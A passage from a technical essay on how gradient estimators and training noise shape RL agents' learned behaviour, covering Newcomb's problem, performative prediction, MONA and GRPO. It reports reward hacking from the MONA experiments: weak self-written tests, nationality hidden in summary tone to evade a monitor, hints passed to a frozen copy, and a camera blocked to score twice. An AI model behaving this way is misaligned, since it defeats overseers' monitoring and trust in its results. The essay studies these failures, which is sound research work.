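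*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator* uses "misspecified" in a third, statistical sense, meaning that no setting of the model's parameters can express the true reward.

The first reading seems more natural for developers who adopt DPO as their objective, and it leads them to the right fix. Larger minibatches would only make training follow the same loss more accurately. In the refusal experiment, the fixes that worked changed the training pairs or added a term to the loss.

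## Does the choice of gradient decide what an agent tries to influence?

To a large extent, yes. Training strengthens a behaviour because of the rewards that the gradient formula credits to it. If the formula leaves out some consequence of the behaviour, training gives the agent no reason to seek or avoid that consequence. (An agent "tries to influence" something, in this sense, if training has favoured its behaviour because of the effect on that thing.)

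The taxonomy's example of gradient misalignment is of this kind: current reinforcement learning approximately produces agents that follow causal decision theory. A decision theory is a rule for choosing between actions. Causal decision theory recommends the action that brings about the best results, holding fixed everything the action cannot affect. Evidential decision theory recommends the action with the highest expected reward when the choice itself is treated as evidence about the world. The two usually recommend the same action, but philosophers study unusual cases in which they don't.

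### Newcomb's problem

The best-known case is Newcomb's problem. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A very accurate predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the player to take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. The player knows all of this.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) explains that two principles conflict here. Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more whatever the opaque box contains, so it dominates taking one, and causal decision theory recommends it. But if the predictor is right 99% of the time, players who take one box win $990,000 on average and players who take both win $11,000, so evidential decision theory recommends taking one.

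Now let a reinforcement learning agent play many times. It takes only the opaque box with probability p. The predictor knows the agent's policy but can't foresee each random draw, so it fills the box with probability p. The expected reward is

J = 1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p)

The slope is +999,000, so the agent should learn to take one box. The score-function estimator, which weights each sampled action by its reward, gives a different answer. Its average is the difference between the two actions' expected rewards at the current p:

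1,000,000p − (1,000,000p + 1,000) = −1,000

The agent therefore learns to take both boxes. As it does so, the predictor fills the box less often, and the average reward falls towards $1,000 a game.

The estimator is unbiased only if the policy affects the reward solely through the action that the agent samples. When the policy also matters in some other way, the true gradient has two parts:

∇J = Σ_a r(a, θ) ∇π(a) + Σ_a π(a) ∇r(a, θ)

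Here π(a) is the probability of action a, and r(a, θ) is its expected reward when the policy has parameters θ. The score-function estimator averages to the first sum. It omits the second, which covers how the reward for each action changes when the policy changes. In Newcomb's problem the first sum is −1,000 and the second is +1,000,000. Neither a constant baseline nor a larger minibatch would restore the second sum.

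The push towards two boxes is also weak compared with the noise. Suppose a single parameter sets p, as in the help-desk model. At p = 0.5 with a good baseline, each estimate is close to either +250,000 or −250,000, and the average is −250. About one time in six, even the average of a million games would point towards taking one box. An agent might therefore take a very long time to learn the behaviour that the bias favours.

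### When the prediction follows the action

The result depends on what the predictor predicts. Suppose it predicts both the policy and the sampled action. This is possible for a language model, because anyone with a copy of its weights and the seed of its random number generator could predict its output. The expected reward is then $1,000,000 for taking one box and $1,000 for taking both. The same estimator now averages +999,000, which is the true gradient.

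| What the predictor foresees | True slope | Average estimate | What the agent learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy | +999,000 | −1,000 | Take both boxes |
| The sampled action | +999,000 | +999,000 | Take one box |

The predictor need not be perfect. If it foresees the sampled action with accuracy q, the average estimate is 1,000,000(2q − 1) − 1,000, which is positive whenever q exceeds 50.05%. Evidential decision theory recommends taking one box above the same accuracy, so the agent in this version behaves as that theory would have it, although nobody has changed the algorithm.

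This may explain an apparent conflict between experiments and theory. Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016) report in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* that unmodified reinforcement learning algorithms reached the solution with the highest expected utility in Newcomb's problem. One would expect this result if their predictor's guesses matched the agent's actual choices.

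Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, study the version in which the predictor foresees the policy. They consider this more realistic for AI because people can know the probabilities a program uses even when its actions are more or less random. In their example, a company tests careful and aggressive driving in a self-driving car on randomly chosen days. Other drivers don't know which style the car is using, so they treat it the same on both kinds of day, and careful driving looks good. But once many of these cars are on the road and known to drive carefully, some drivers will cut in front of them. The test misses this effect of the cars' reputation because it measures only the effect of their actions.

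Their theorem concerns value-based agents, which estimate the reward for each action and mostly choose the action with the highest estimate. Suppose such an agent gradually stops exploring but still tries every action infinitely often, and its estimates become accurate. If its policy converges, the final policy must be "ratifiable", meaning that every action it uses is a best action given that the agent follows that policy.

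In their version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box holds 10 points or nothing and the transparent box holds 5. An agent whose policy is to take only the opaque box earns 10. When it occasionally explores by taking both, it earns 15, because the opaque box is still full. Its estimate of the value of taking both rises until it switches, and the predictor then stops filling the opaque box. The agent ends up with 5 points a game. Taking both boxes is the only ratifiable policy, even though it earns the least of any available policy.

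Ratifiable and optimal policies sometimes coincide. In Death in Damascus, a man can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death goes wherever it predicts he will be. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to toss a fair coin. With slightly different rewards, the best policy is to flee two times out of three, and agents that reduced their randomness slowly enough reliably learned it. An agent that always strongly prefers one action, apart from occasional exploration, cannot settle on a fair coin toss. An agent that stops exploring too early may get stuck on any fixed action, including taking one box.

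### Do current methods produce causal decision theorists?

The taxonomy's claim holds in environments where something responds to the agent's policy, provided the algorithm assigns credit only to sampled actions. Bell and colleagues support it for value-based agents but leave policy gradients, which include the score-function estimator and GRPO, for future work. The arithmetic above extends the conclusion to the simplest policy gradient.

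In most language model training, by contrast, a program checks the answer or a judge grades it, so the reward depends only on the text that the model sampled. The second part of the gradient is then zero, and both decision theories recommend the same answer. Such training doesn't particularly favour either theory, so the model's behaviour with a real predictor depends on how it generalises from other training.

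An agent's behaviour can also depend on how its overseer assigns reward. Oesterheld (2019) analyses an agent that maximises the score it receives from an overseer, who scores actions by their expected value. Depending on the situation, either the agent's decision theory or the overseer's may describe the agent's behaviour. For example, an overseer who accepts evidential decision theory might read the agent's answer to Newcomb's problem and give a higher score for choosing one box. The agent would then choose one box even if it reasons causally about its own score.

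If developers want the agent to earn as much as possible against a predictor that foresees its policy, they can call the gradient misspecified without settling the philosophical dispute, because J is the average of the money earned.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

The same kind of missing term can produce behaviour that developers want. Suppose the help-desk model announces the probability p that a toy will sell out this week. The announcement makes customers rush to buy the toy, so the true probability becomes q = 0.2 + 0.5p. The model's loss is the squared error between the announced probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the toy sells out and 0 if it doesn't.

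The expected loss is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². In ordinary training the outcome is a recorded number, so the gradient treats q as a constant and equals 2(p − q), or p − 0.4. Programmers can enforce this with a stop-gradient, an instruction to treat a quantity as constant when differentiating even though it depends on the parameters. Training settles at p = 0.4. When the model announces 40%, the toy sells out 40% of the time, so the forecast is accurate, with an expected loss of 0.24.

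The full gradient also includes the effect of the announcement on q, which adds 0.5 − p. The total is +0.1 for every p, so descent on the full gradient lowers p to 0. The model then announces that the toy will never sell out. This forecast is wrong, because the toy sells out 20% of the time, but its expected loss is only 0.20.

The loss can fall while accuracy gets worse because the loss is the sum of q(1 − q), which measures the uncertainty of the event, and (p − q)², which measures the inaccuracy of the forecast. Announcing 0 instead of 0.4 raises the second term from 0 to 0.04, but it also makes the event easier to predict, which reduces the first term from 0.24 to 0.16.

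*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) introduced a general framework for predictions that influence their targets. It calls a predictor "performatively stable" if it is the best response to the outcomes it causes. In the toy example, the stable prediction is 40%. The paper also gives conditions under which repeated retraining reaches such a point and the loss there is nearly minimal. If the help-desk model first predicts 90% and the developers refit it to the resulting frequency each time, its next predictions are 65% and 52.5%, and the distance from 40% halves every round.

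*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that a stable point can be arbitrarily worse than the optimum, and that methods for finding stable points can converge to the point with the highest loss. This happens in the toy example if customers react more strongly, with q = 0.1 + 0.8p. The stop-gradient then leads to an accurate forecast of 50%, with an expected loss of 0.25, the highest possible. Announcing either 0% or 100% would reduce the expected loss to 0.10, though both forecasts would be wrong by 10 percentage points.

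### Can a better score make honest forecasts pay?

Squared error is a proper scoring rule, which means forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. This guarantee fails when the forecast affects the event. As *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out, most work on these rules assumes that the forecast has no such effect, an assumption McCarthy stated explicitly in 1956. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022), Chan shows that proper scoring rules can reward experts for manipulating the world, and constructs a simple class of rules that avoids this in his model.

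*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that such repairs have limits. It proves that, for a broad range of ways in which forecasts might influence events, the forecast with the best expected score is almost never accurate. The proof covers forecasts that give every outcome a probability strictly between 0 and 1. With two possible outcomes, a designer who knows a limit on the forecast's influence can choose a scoring rule that makes the error as small as desired. But the penalty for a given error must then vary enormously across probabilities, so a model trained this way might forecast some probabilities much less well than others. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

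They also simulated forecasts of five outcomes, with influence chosen at random, and scored the forecasts by squared error. The best-scoring forecast was on average 0.10 away from the true probabilities. The simulations used simple linear models, so this figure is weak evidence of how much a real forecaster would distort its reports.

Changing the gradient avoids this difficulty. In *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson show that, with a strictly proper score, accurate forecasts are exactly the performatively stable ones. They compare this to a forecaster that follows causal decision theory and believes that its forecast has no causal influence on the event. Its ratifiable forecasts are the accurate ones. Ignoring the event's dependence on the forecast makes this forecaster honest, though the same omission costs an agent a million dollars in Newcomb's problem.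 A forecaster that maximised its score with evidential decision theory would choose the inaccurate optimum.

Treutlein and Hudson also warn that training a forecaster with policy gradients would bring back the distortion. Suppose the help-desk model samples its announcement from two options, 0% and 40%, and receives the squared error as a penalty. Customers react to the sampled announcement, so the score-function estimator includes their reaction. It favours 0%, because the average penalty is 0.20 for 0% and 0.24 for 40%. In Newcomb's problem, the estimator missed the predictor's response because the predictor reacted to the policy instead of the sampled action. A developer therefore can't tell from an algorithm's name which effects it credits.

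Accuracy is not always enough to prevent harm, either. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers withdraw their money if the forecast alarms them, and the formula for their reaction is chosen so that forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all accurate. With a stop-gradient, a model that starts below 60% settles at 10%, and one that starts above 60% settles at 90%. Training doesn't favour the 90% forecast for its effect on the bank, but the bank is still likely to fail if the model settles there. Including the readers' reaction in the gradient could be worse, because the lowest possible squared error comes from forecasting a run with certainty, which causes one about 95% of the time.

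Treutlein and Hudson prefer the stop-gradient for a model that must forecast events it can influence, because the model then reports accurately and does not choose among accurate reports to serve a goal. They consider it safer still to ask only about things the model cannot influence.

### An outer loop can restore the missing effect

A developer who relies on the gradient omitting an effect may add it back by accident. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, study algorithms that could improve their results by changing the data they later receive. For example, a news recommender could predict clicks better by driving away readers whose tastes are hard to predict. In the paper's terms, such an incentive is hidden if the algorithm would not learn to act on it even with unlimited training, and revealed if it would.

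In the first of two small tests, a model predicts two random numbers, each with an average of zero, so it should predict zero for both. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number has no variance at the next step. This bad prediction adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now but reduces the error later.

In the second test, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move.

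| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating costs half a point now and adds a full point to the next reward. The developers want the agent to consider only the present reward and therefore defect, since an agent that ignores the future has no incentive to shape its later data. This is close to Newcomb's problem, with the agent's previous move as the predictor. If the agent cooperates with a steady probability c, its average reward is 0.5c − 0.5, so the long-run slope is +0.5. A score-function estimator that credits each action only with its immediate reward gives an average slope of −0.5. In this case, the estimator leaves out the effect on the next reward intentionally.

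Without an outer loop, ordinary gradient descent passed the first test, and the short-sighted score-function estimator passed the second. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many copies of a model in parallel to tune settings such as the learning rate. At regular intervals, it replaces the parameters and settings of the worst-performing 20% with those of the best 20%, then randomly changes the copied settings. The loss and the rewards stayed the same, but with large populations the models often failed both tests.

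The outer loop restores the missing term because it compares whole policies. A copy that usually cooperates benefits from its earlier cooperation, so it tends to outperform a copy that defects, and the outer loop makes more copies of it. This happened even when the loop compared the copies after every step, because a copy that cooperates now probably also cooperated one step earlier and so receives a higher reward now.

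That correlation can mislead an agent even without an outer loop. Krueger and colleagues tested Q-learning, a value-based method, set to ignore future rewards and with a fixed 10% exploration rate. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. It mostly cooperated after having cooperated, for a reward of 0, and defected after having defected, for a reward of −0.5, so the two actions could look equally good. Bell and colleagues' theorem does not rule this out, because it assumes that exploration fades away. A method that should ignore the effects of its past behaviour can therefore fail to do so, at least for some time.

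A remedy called context swapping moves each model to a different copy of the environment at every step, so the benefit of a model's cooperation goes to another model. This reduced unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen without an outer loop, except with small populations and very short intervals, where cooperation still reached 20%.

They also simulated a news recommender in which showing an article increased readers' interest in its topic and affected how often different kinds of readers returned. In 20 paired trials, recommenders with population-based training became accurate faster, but also changed the readership and its interests faster. At accuracies above 60%, they caused more change than ordinary recommenders with the same accuracy. Context swapping did not work well here. Because the simulation made such changes inevitable, the results show that an outer loop can increase them,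 but not how much this matters on a real news site.

### Withholding later rewards on purpose

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, leave out an effect deliberately to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its developers would not want. They are concerned with hacks that take several steps, where an early action sets up a later reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with its immediate reward plus the expected rewards that follow it. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, credits it only with

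r^I + r^A

where r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The overseer makes this judgement without seeing what the action leads to. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that look sensible to the overseer.

Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Easy and thorough tests both earn 0.9 for being correct, but the program then earns 1.0 if the tests are easy and 0.6 if they are thorough. Ordinary training therefore gives easy tests an advantage of 0.4. MONA gives neither kind an advantage, so the choice depends on what the agent already tends to do. If the overseer adds 0.1 for thorough tests, MONA favours those.

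Farquhar and colleagues prove a version of this claim using causal diagrams. An agent has a "control incentive" on something if it could get more reward by controlling it directly. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent has this incentive on all later states and rewards. Under MONA, it has the incentive only on the current state, the immediate reward and the overseer's approval, so it could still gain by misleading the overseer about its current action.

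They tested MONA in three environments, giving both methods the same rewards in each comparison.

- In the first, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Over ten runs, ordinary training led to simple tests and high rewards, but the code did badly on better tests that the model never saw. MONA earned lower rewards in training and produced code that did better on the hidden tests.
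- In the second, the same model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from its summary alone. In the invented data, the right decision matched nationality every time and matched the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. Over five runs, ordinary training led the model to hide nationality in the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality found almost nothing. Changing the nationality on the application greatly reduced the ordinary model's score and left the MONA model's unchanged.
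- In the third, an agent on a grid earned a point for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ended the game when it saw this happen. Agents that optimised over a longer horizon learned to block the camera with one box and score twice. The MONA agent pushed in a single box.

These environments were designed to tempt the agent, and the coding model started with a prompt telling it to be a bad programmer, which left room for training to improve it. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that this probably affected how it explored and learned.

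In a further experiment on loans, a frozen copy of the model finished the task, and the approval was a score of that copy's decision rather than a judgement made in advance. The model being trained soon learned to pass hints about nationality to the frozen copy, because basing approval on actual results had put the later reward back into the gradient.

An agent trained with MONA will not learn excellent strategies that the overseer fails to appreciate. MONA also does not prevent hacks that take a single step, such as writing code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025 and considered closer monitoring a better first step for them.

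MONA's gradient is a biased estimate of the gradient of the total reward, because it leaves out how each action affects later rewards. The coding model trained with it still did better at what the developers wanted, because the total reward was a flawed measure of good code and the bias kept the model from exploiting one of the flaws. If the reward had been flawless, the same bias would only have made planning harder.

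### What the reward leaves undecided

Krueger and colleagues conclude that choosing an algorithm is part of specifying a task, because the algorithm helps determine how a model reaches the goal set by the loss or reward. The alignment researcher Alex Turner argues more broadly that it is misleading to predict what an agent will pursue by asking which policy would earn the most reward. Reward affects an agent only through updates to the computations that produced its behaviour, so the result depends on what the agent tried and how the algorithm assigned credit.

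Turner imagines an agent that has always earned 1 point for reaching raspberries. It now faces a maze with a blueberry worth 100 points. If the agent never enters the maze, no update will strengthen its tendency to go for blueberries. An agent that understood its own training might stay out on purpose, to avoid coming to want blueberries.

Critics replied that an agent able to foresee how the blueberry would change it could also foresee the 100 points and would pursue them. This assumes that the agent chooses actions by their predicted reward, which is part of what Turner disputes. One critic also argued that a policy's lower loss is a strong reason to expect gradient descent to find it, though not a guarantee. That seems fair as a default, but the experiments with population-based training and MONA show that the result can vary a lot even when the rewards stay the same.

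Turner's example works even with an unbiased gradient. If the agent enters the maze with probability p and otherwise takes a raspberry, the exact gradient for a single parameter is 99p(1 − p). This is about 25 when p is 0.5, about 0.1 when p is 0.001, and zero when the agent never enters. So an agent can follow the correct gradient and still never pursue the largest reward. A biased gradient can also improve behaviour, as it did for the MONA agents. To judge whether a bias is harmful, developers need to know which effects it removes from the update and whether they wanted the agent to pursue those effects.

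## Does zero-mean noise only slow learning down?

Zero-mean noise can affect which behaviour a model ends up with, as well as how fast it learns. In the bound for SGD, it only slows learning, because small enough steps average it out. But that bound describes the average over all possible training runs, and a developer gets only one. In reinforcement learning, the noise in each step also affects which data the agent sees next. Finally, the bound doesn't distinguish between solutions with the same loss.

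### When the policy chooses its own data

*Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas et al., 2020) studies a two-armed bandit, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two options ("arms") and must discover their rewards. The better arm always gives a reward of 1 and the worse arm 0. As in the help-desk example, one parameter θ sets the probability p of choosing the better arm.

Their agent follows the natural policy gradient, which divides the ordinary gradient by a measure of how strongly the parameters affect the policy. Here both equal p(1 − p), so the true natural gradient is +1 at every p, and exact updates would raise θ steadily. With a baseline b, a single draw gives the estimate

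(1 − b)/p after the better arm, or b/(1 − p) after the worse arm.

These add up to (1 − b) + b = 1 when weighted by the probability of each draw, so the estimate is unbiased for any b.

Chung and colleagues set b to −1. When both arms are equally likely, the gradient estimate is then +4 if the agent draws the better arm and −2 if it draws the worse one. The estimate is correct on average, but each draw of the worse arm makes that arm more likely to be drawn again. Each such draw lowers θ by at least the learning rate γ, so p shrinks exponentially over a run of them, and the agent may never draw the better arm again. An agent that starts at even odds has about a 24% chance of never drawing the better arm with a learning rate of 0.5, and about a 0.2% chance with a learning rate of 0.1.

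An agent can also get trapped after it has nearly learned the right answer. Suppose p has reached 99% and the learning rate is 0.1. One draw of the worse arm gives an estimate of −100, which cuts p to 0.4%. From there, the agent has about a 95% chance of never drawing the better arm again.

Chung and colleagues ran this agent 100 times, for 200 steps each, at three learning rates. It ended on the worse arm in 5%, 14% and 22% of runs, from the lowest learning rate to the highest. They call this behaviour "committal" because the agent commits to whichever action it happens to draw. The risk arises when the reward minus the baseline is positive even for a bad action. The help-desk model had the same weakness without a baseline, since every guess earned 8 points and made further guessing more likely.

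The ordinary policy gradient is safer because it does not divide by p(1 − p), so its updates become small when the agent is nearly certain. Chung and colleagues prove that in the two-armed problem it converges to the better arm whatever the baseline. But convergence can be slow. With a baseline of −1, a learning rate of 1 and a starting p of 1%, about 9% of runs never draw the better arm in the first 1,000 steps.

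Going by the footnote in *A misalignment taxonomy*, a trapped agent would count as underfit misalignment, because its failure comes from gradient variance. But the post's remedy of longer training would not help, because an agent that keeps choosing the worse arm only commits to it more firmly.

### Equal variance, different outcomes

It would be natural to blame the size of the variance. In the two-armed problem it equals (1 − p − b)²/(p(1 − p)), which for most baselines grows without limit as p approaches 0 or 1, while standard convergence proofs assume that it stays below some limit. To separate the effect of variance from that of commitment, Chung and colleagues compared baselines equally far above and below the one that minimises variance. Such pairs always have the same variance. At even odds, for example:

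| Baseline | Estimate after better arm | Estimate after worse arm | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | +4 | −2 | +1 | 9 |
| 0.5 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| 2 | −2 | +4 | +1 | 9 |

With a baseline of 2, every draw makes the drawn arm less likely, so the agent keeps trying the other one. Chung and colleagues prove that a baseline more than 1 below the minimum-variance baseline can trap the agent on the worse arm, while any baseline less than 1 above or below it leads the agent to the better arm. If the baseline is 1 or more above it, θ eventually passes any given level, but they do not prove that it stays above that level.

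With three arms, even an agent with the minimum-variance baseline can settle on a suboptimal arm. Suppose the arms pay 1, 0.7 and 0, and the agent initially chooses them with probabilities of about 0.6%, 12% and 88%. In a set of 15 runs, some agents with the minimum-variance baseline settled on the arm that pays 0.7, as did some with a baseline 0.5 lower. No agent with a baseline 0.5 higher settled on that arm.

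The minimum-variance baseline fails because it depends most on the rarest arm. For the natural policy gradient, it is an average of the arms' rewards, each weighted by one divided by the arm's probability. Suppose the agent has learned to avoid the worst arm and now draws the best arm 5% of the time, the middle arm 94% and the worst arm 1%. The baseline is then only 0.17. The middle arm's reward of 0.7 is above that, so the arm becomes even more likely each time the agent draws it.

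A baseline between 0.7 and 1 avoids this. At 0.85, the best arm counts as +0.15 and the others as −0.15 and −0.85, so every draw makes the best arm more likely. Chung and colleagues prove that with such a baseline the agent is certain to converge on the best arm in this problem, although the variance is higher. But choosing the baseline requires knowing the two highest rewards, which the agent is supposed to discover.

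A more practical remedy is to draw actions from a separate policy that keeps trying all of them, and to reweight the results so that the gradient stays unbiased. The natural policy gradient then converges to the best arm with any bounded baseline, as long as the smallest probability of trying an arm falls more slowly than one over the square root of the number of steps. Starting conditions also matter, since the minimum-variance baseline worked very well when the three arms began with equal probabilities.

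The evidence from larger problems is less clear. Chung and colleagues built a grid of four rooms, with the best goal in the furthest room and two lesser goals nearer. With the natural policy gradient, agents with low baselines settled on a policy early, and those with the lowest never learned to reach any goal in time. With the ordinary policy gradient, high and low baselines of equal variance produced similar results. In a further test with rescaled baselines, higher baselines kept the agent exploring longer but reduced its reward.

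### How fast can an agent safely commit?

Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, turn commitment into a number. Suppose the agent draws the same action a at every step, and let π_t(a) be its probability after t updates. The committal rate is

κ(a) = the supremum of all k ≥ 0 for which t^k · [1 − π_t(a)] stays bounded as t grows

The rate is 1 if the chance of drawing anything else falls like 1/t, 2 if it falls like 1/t², and infinite if it falls exponentially.

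Their main theorem is that an algorithm learning from its own draws can be guaranteed to reach the best policy only if its committal rate is at most 1 for every worse action. If the agent's chance of trying another action at step t falls as 1/t, the chances summed over all steps grow without limit, so it is certain to try one eventually, whereas with 1/t² the sum is finite and it may never do so.

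| Method | Committal rate on worse actions | Error with exact gradients | Result with sampled gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient | 1 | Falls like 1/t | Converges to the best action |
| Natural policy gradient | Infinite | Falls exponentially | May settle on a worse action |
| Gradient rescaled to length 1 | Infinite | Falls exponentially | May settle on a worse action |
| Natural policy gradient, baseline between the two highest rewards | 0 | Falls exponentially | Converges to the best action |

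The two methods that can fail with sampled gradients are much faster than the ordinary policy gradient when gradients are exact. Mei and colleagues prove a trade-off for a broad class of algorithms that commit equally fast to the best action and to some worse one. Such an algorithm cannot both be certain to reach the best policy and have some chance of converging faster than 1/t. The last method in the table avoids this trade-off because its baseline already separates the best action from the rest.

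A low committal rate does not guarantee success. An algorithm that never changes its policy has a rate of zero and learns nothing. An agent whose baseline exceeds every reward keeps switching between actions forever. The theory also assumes that an action always earns the same reward.

Mei and colleagues suggest that this trade-off explains why reinforcement learning results vary so much between random seeds, because popular algorithms such as PPO resemble the natural policy gradient. The resemblance is loose, since PPO also clips its updates. They recommend running several copies and keeping the best. If five copies each had an independent 20% chance of failing, all five would fail only about once in 3,000 attempts.

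*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023), by members of both groups, explains why the usual baseline works. It proves that the natural policy gradient is certain to converge to the best action if the baseline is the expected reward under the current policy. In the two-armed problem this baseline is p, so the estimate is (1 − p)/p for the better arm and p/(1 − p) for the worse one. Both are positive, so even a draw of the worse arm raises θ. The variance still has no upper limit, so the baseline must help by making the updates less aggressive. When an action's rewards vary, the proof uses a learning rate calculated from the true expected rewards, which a real agent would not know.

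### When luck picks the correct answer

GRPO's group average estimates the expected reward. Wrong answers usually score below this average, so using it helps keep a model from committing to them. But every correct answer scores above the average, so the model can still commit to whichever correct answer it happens to sample.

Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, demonstrate this with a small artificial policy that chooses among 20 outputs, three of them correct. They gave the three correct outputs equal initial probabilities and trained the policy with GRPO for 300 steps, using five random seeds. In every run, one correct output came to dominate the other two. The first output dominated in three runs, and the second and third in one each. The total probability of a correct output stayed high throughout.

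The exact gradient would have kept the three outputs equally likely, but sampling makes their probabilities unequal. If a group contains two copies of the first output and one of the second, the first gets twice the push, because all correct outputs in a group have the same advantage. The first output is then more likely to appear in the next group, where it will tend to get a larger push again. Once the probabilities are unequal, even the exact gradient gives the most likely output the largest push, since each correct output's average push is proportional to its probability.

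Outputs that become unlikely may disappear from training. If outputs are sampled in groups of eight, one with a probability of 1% appears in only about 8% of groups, and the other groups can't directly reinforce it.

Real language models rarely start with equal probabilities. When Lochab and colleagues gave the three correct outputs starting shares of 41%, 32% and 27%, the output that started at 41% won in all five runs. A fairly small head start can matter more than luck, although five runs are too few to say how often.

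They also trained language models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters with a version of GRPO that favours underrepresented correct answers. On AIME 2024, this version raised the proportion of problems that a model solved at least once in 64 attempts by up to 10 percentage points, or three of the 30 problems. This suggests that ordinary GRPO had narrowed the models' range of correct answers, but it does not show that chance determined which answers survived.

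Such a collapse matters for alignment if the correct answers differ in a way that the reward doesn't measure. Suppose the help-desk model can answer a parcel question correctly with or without first checking the customer's identity, and earns 10 points either way. Two training runs with identical rewards and data could then produce one model that checks and another that does not. Keeping the run with the highest reward would not rule out the model that skips the check, because both score the same.

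None of the taxonomy's labels describes the unlucky run very well. The model has learned the objective fully, so it is not underfit, and its gradient may have been unbiased. The developers did not reward the identity check, which is a failure of specification, but sampling noise determined whether that failure had any effect.

### Drift among equally good solutions

Noise can also favour some solutions over others when the agent does not choose its own data. The two-habit example left this out because its noise had the same size everywhere. Take a model with two parameters, u and v, whose output is their product. The output should be 1, but each training label is off by a random error ε that averages zero. The loss on one example is

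(uv − 1 − ε)²/2

Every pair with uv = 1, such as u = v = 1 or u = 2 and v = 0.5, has the same expected loss and an average gradient of zero. An algorithm that used the exact gradient would stay at whichever of these points it started from.

Let r = uv − 1 − ε be the residual. A step of SGD changes u to u − γrv and v to v − γru. Subtracting and adding these gives

new (u − v) = (1 + γr)(u − v)

new (u + v) = (1 − γr)(u + v)

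and multiplying the two equations gives

new (u² − v²) = (1 − γ²r²)(u² − v²)

Positive and negative errors cancel in the average step, but since r² is never negative, noise of either sign shrinks the difference between u² and v² as long as γr is small. The smaller parameter also receives larger random updates, because its gradient contains the larger parameter, so its square grows on average relative to the larger parameter's square.

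Suppose the learning rate is 0.1 and each ε is +0.5 or −0.5 with equal probability. Starting from u = 2 and v = 0.5, the difference u² − v² falls from 3.75 to about 0.2 after 1,000 steps, which leaves u and v roughly 10% apart. With more training they become nearly equal. The drift per step is proportional to the square of the learning rate, so halving the rate and doubling the number of steps halves the total drift.

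The loss is also flattest where u and v are equal. When uv = 1, the total curvature, or trace of the Hessian, equals u² + v², which falls from 4.25 at the starting point to 2 at u = v = 1. *Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023) cites more general proofs, by Blanc and colleagues and Damian and colleagues, that SGD with noisy labels implicitly penalises this trace. It also cites work by HaoChen and colleagues in which noise that depends on the parameters produces such a bias, but Gaussian noise of equal size in every direction does not. DP-SGD adds the latter kind, so this drift should not be a major effect of its privacy noise.

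### How noise can remove neurons

Chen and colleagues describe a stronger effect, in which noise pulls training toward a simpler network even when this raises the loss. They study "invariant sets", regions of parameter space that SGD cannot leave once it enters them. If two neurons in the same layer have identical incoming and outgoing weights, they receive identical updates and stay identical. If all of a neuron's weights are zero, its gradient is usually zero on every example, so the weights stay at zero. The pairs with u = v in the previous example also form an invariant set.

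Near such a set, the noise is proportional to the distance from it, and such noise tends to pull training closer. For example, if each step multiplies a number by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability, its average grows by 5% a step, to about 130 times its starting value after 100 steps. But one rise and one fall multiply the number by 0.9, so 50 of each shrink it to about 0.5% of its starting value. Most runs approach zero, and the average grows only because a few runs have unusually many rises.

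For a single parameter θ with an invariant set at zero, Chen and colleagues model SGD as a continuous random process and prove that noise attracts training to zero if

F″(0) + D″(0)/2 > 0

Here F is the average training loss, F″(0) is its curvature at zero, and D measures the strength of the noise, which is proportional to the learning rate divided by the minibatch size. If zero is a local maximum of the loss, the curvature there is negative, so exact gradient descent would move away from zero. If the noise is strong enough, SGD approaches zero instead. A lower learning rate or larger minibatches can reverse this by reducing D.

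They report such attraction in trained deep networks, which often ended up with vanishing or duplicate neurons. They see this mostly as a benefit, because simpler networks can perform better on new data, and they use it to explain why a long early phase with a high learning rate helps.

Under the same condition, noise could most easily remove neurons that lower the loss only slightly, and these might include a neuron that serves only a rare habit. The model would then fail to learn the habit, even with longer training at the same learning rate. This is an inference from the formula, not an experimental finding.

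### Can a model learn as well without noise?

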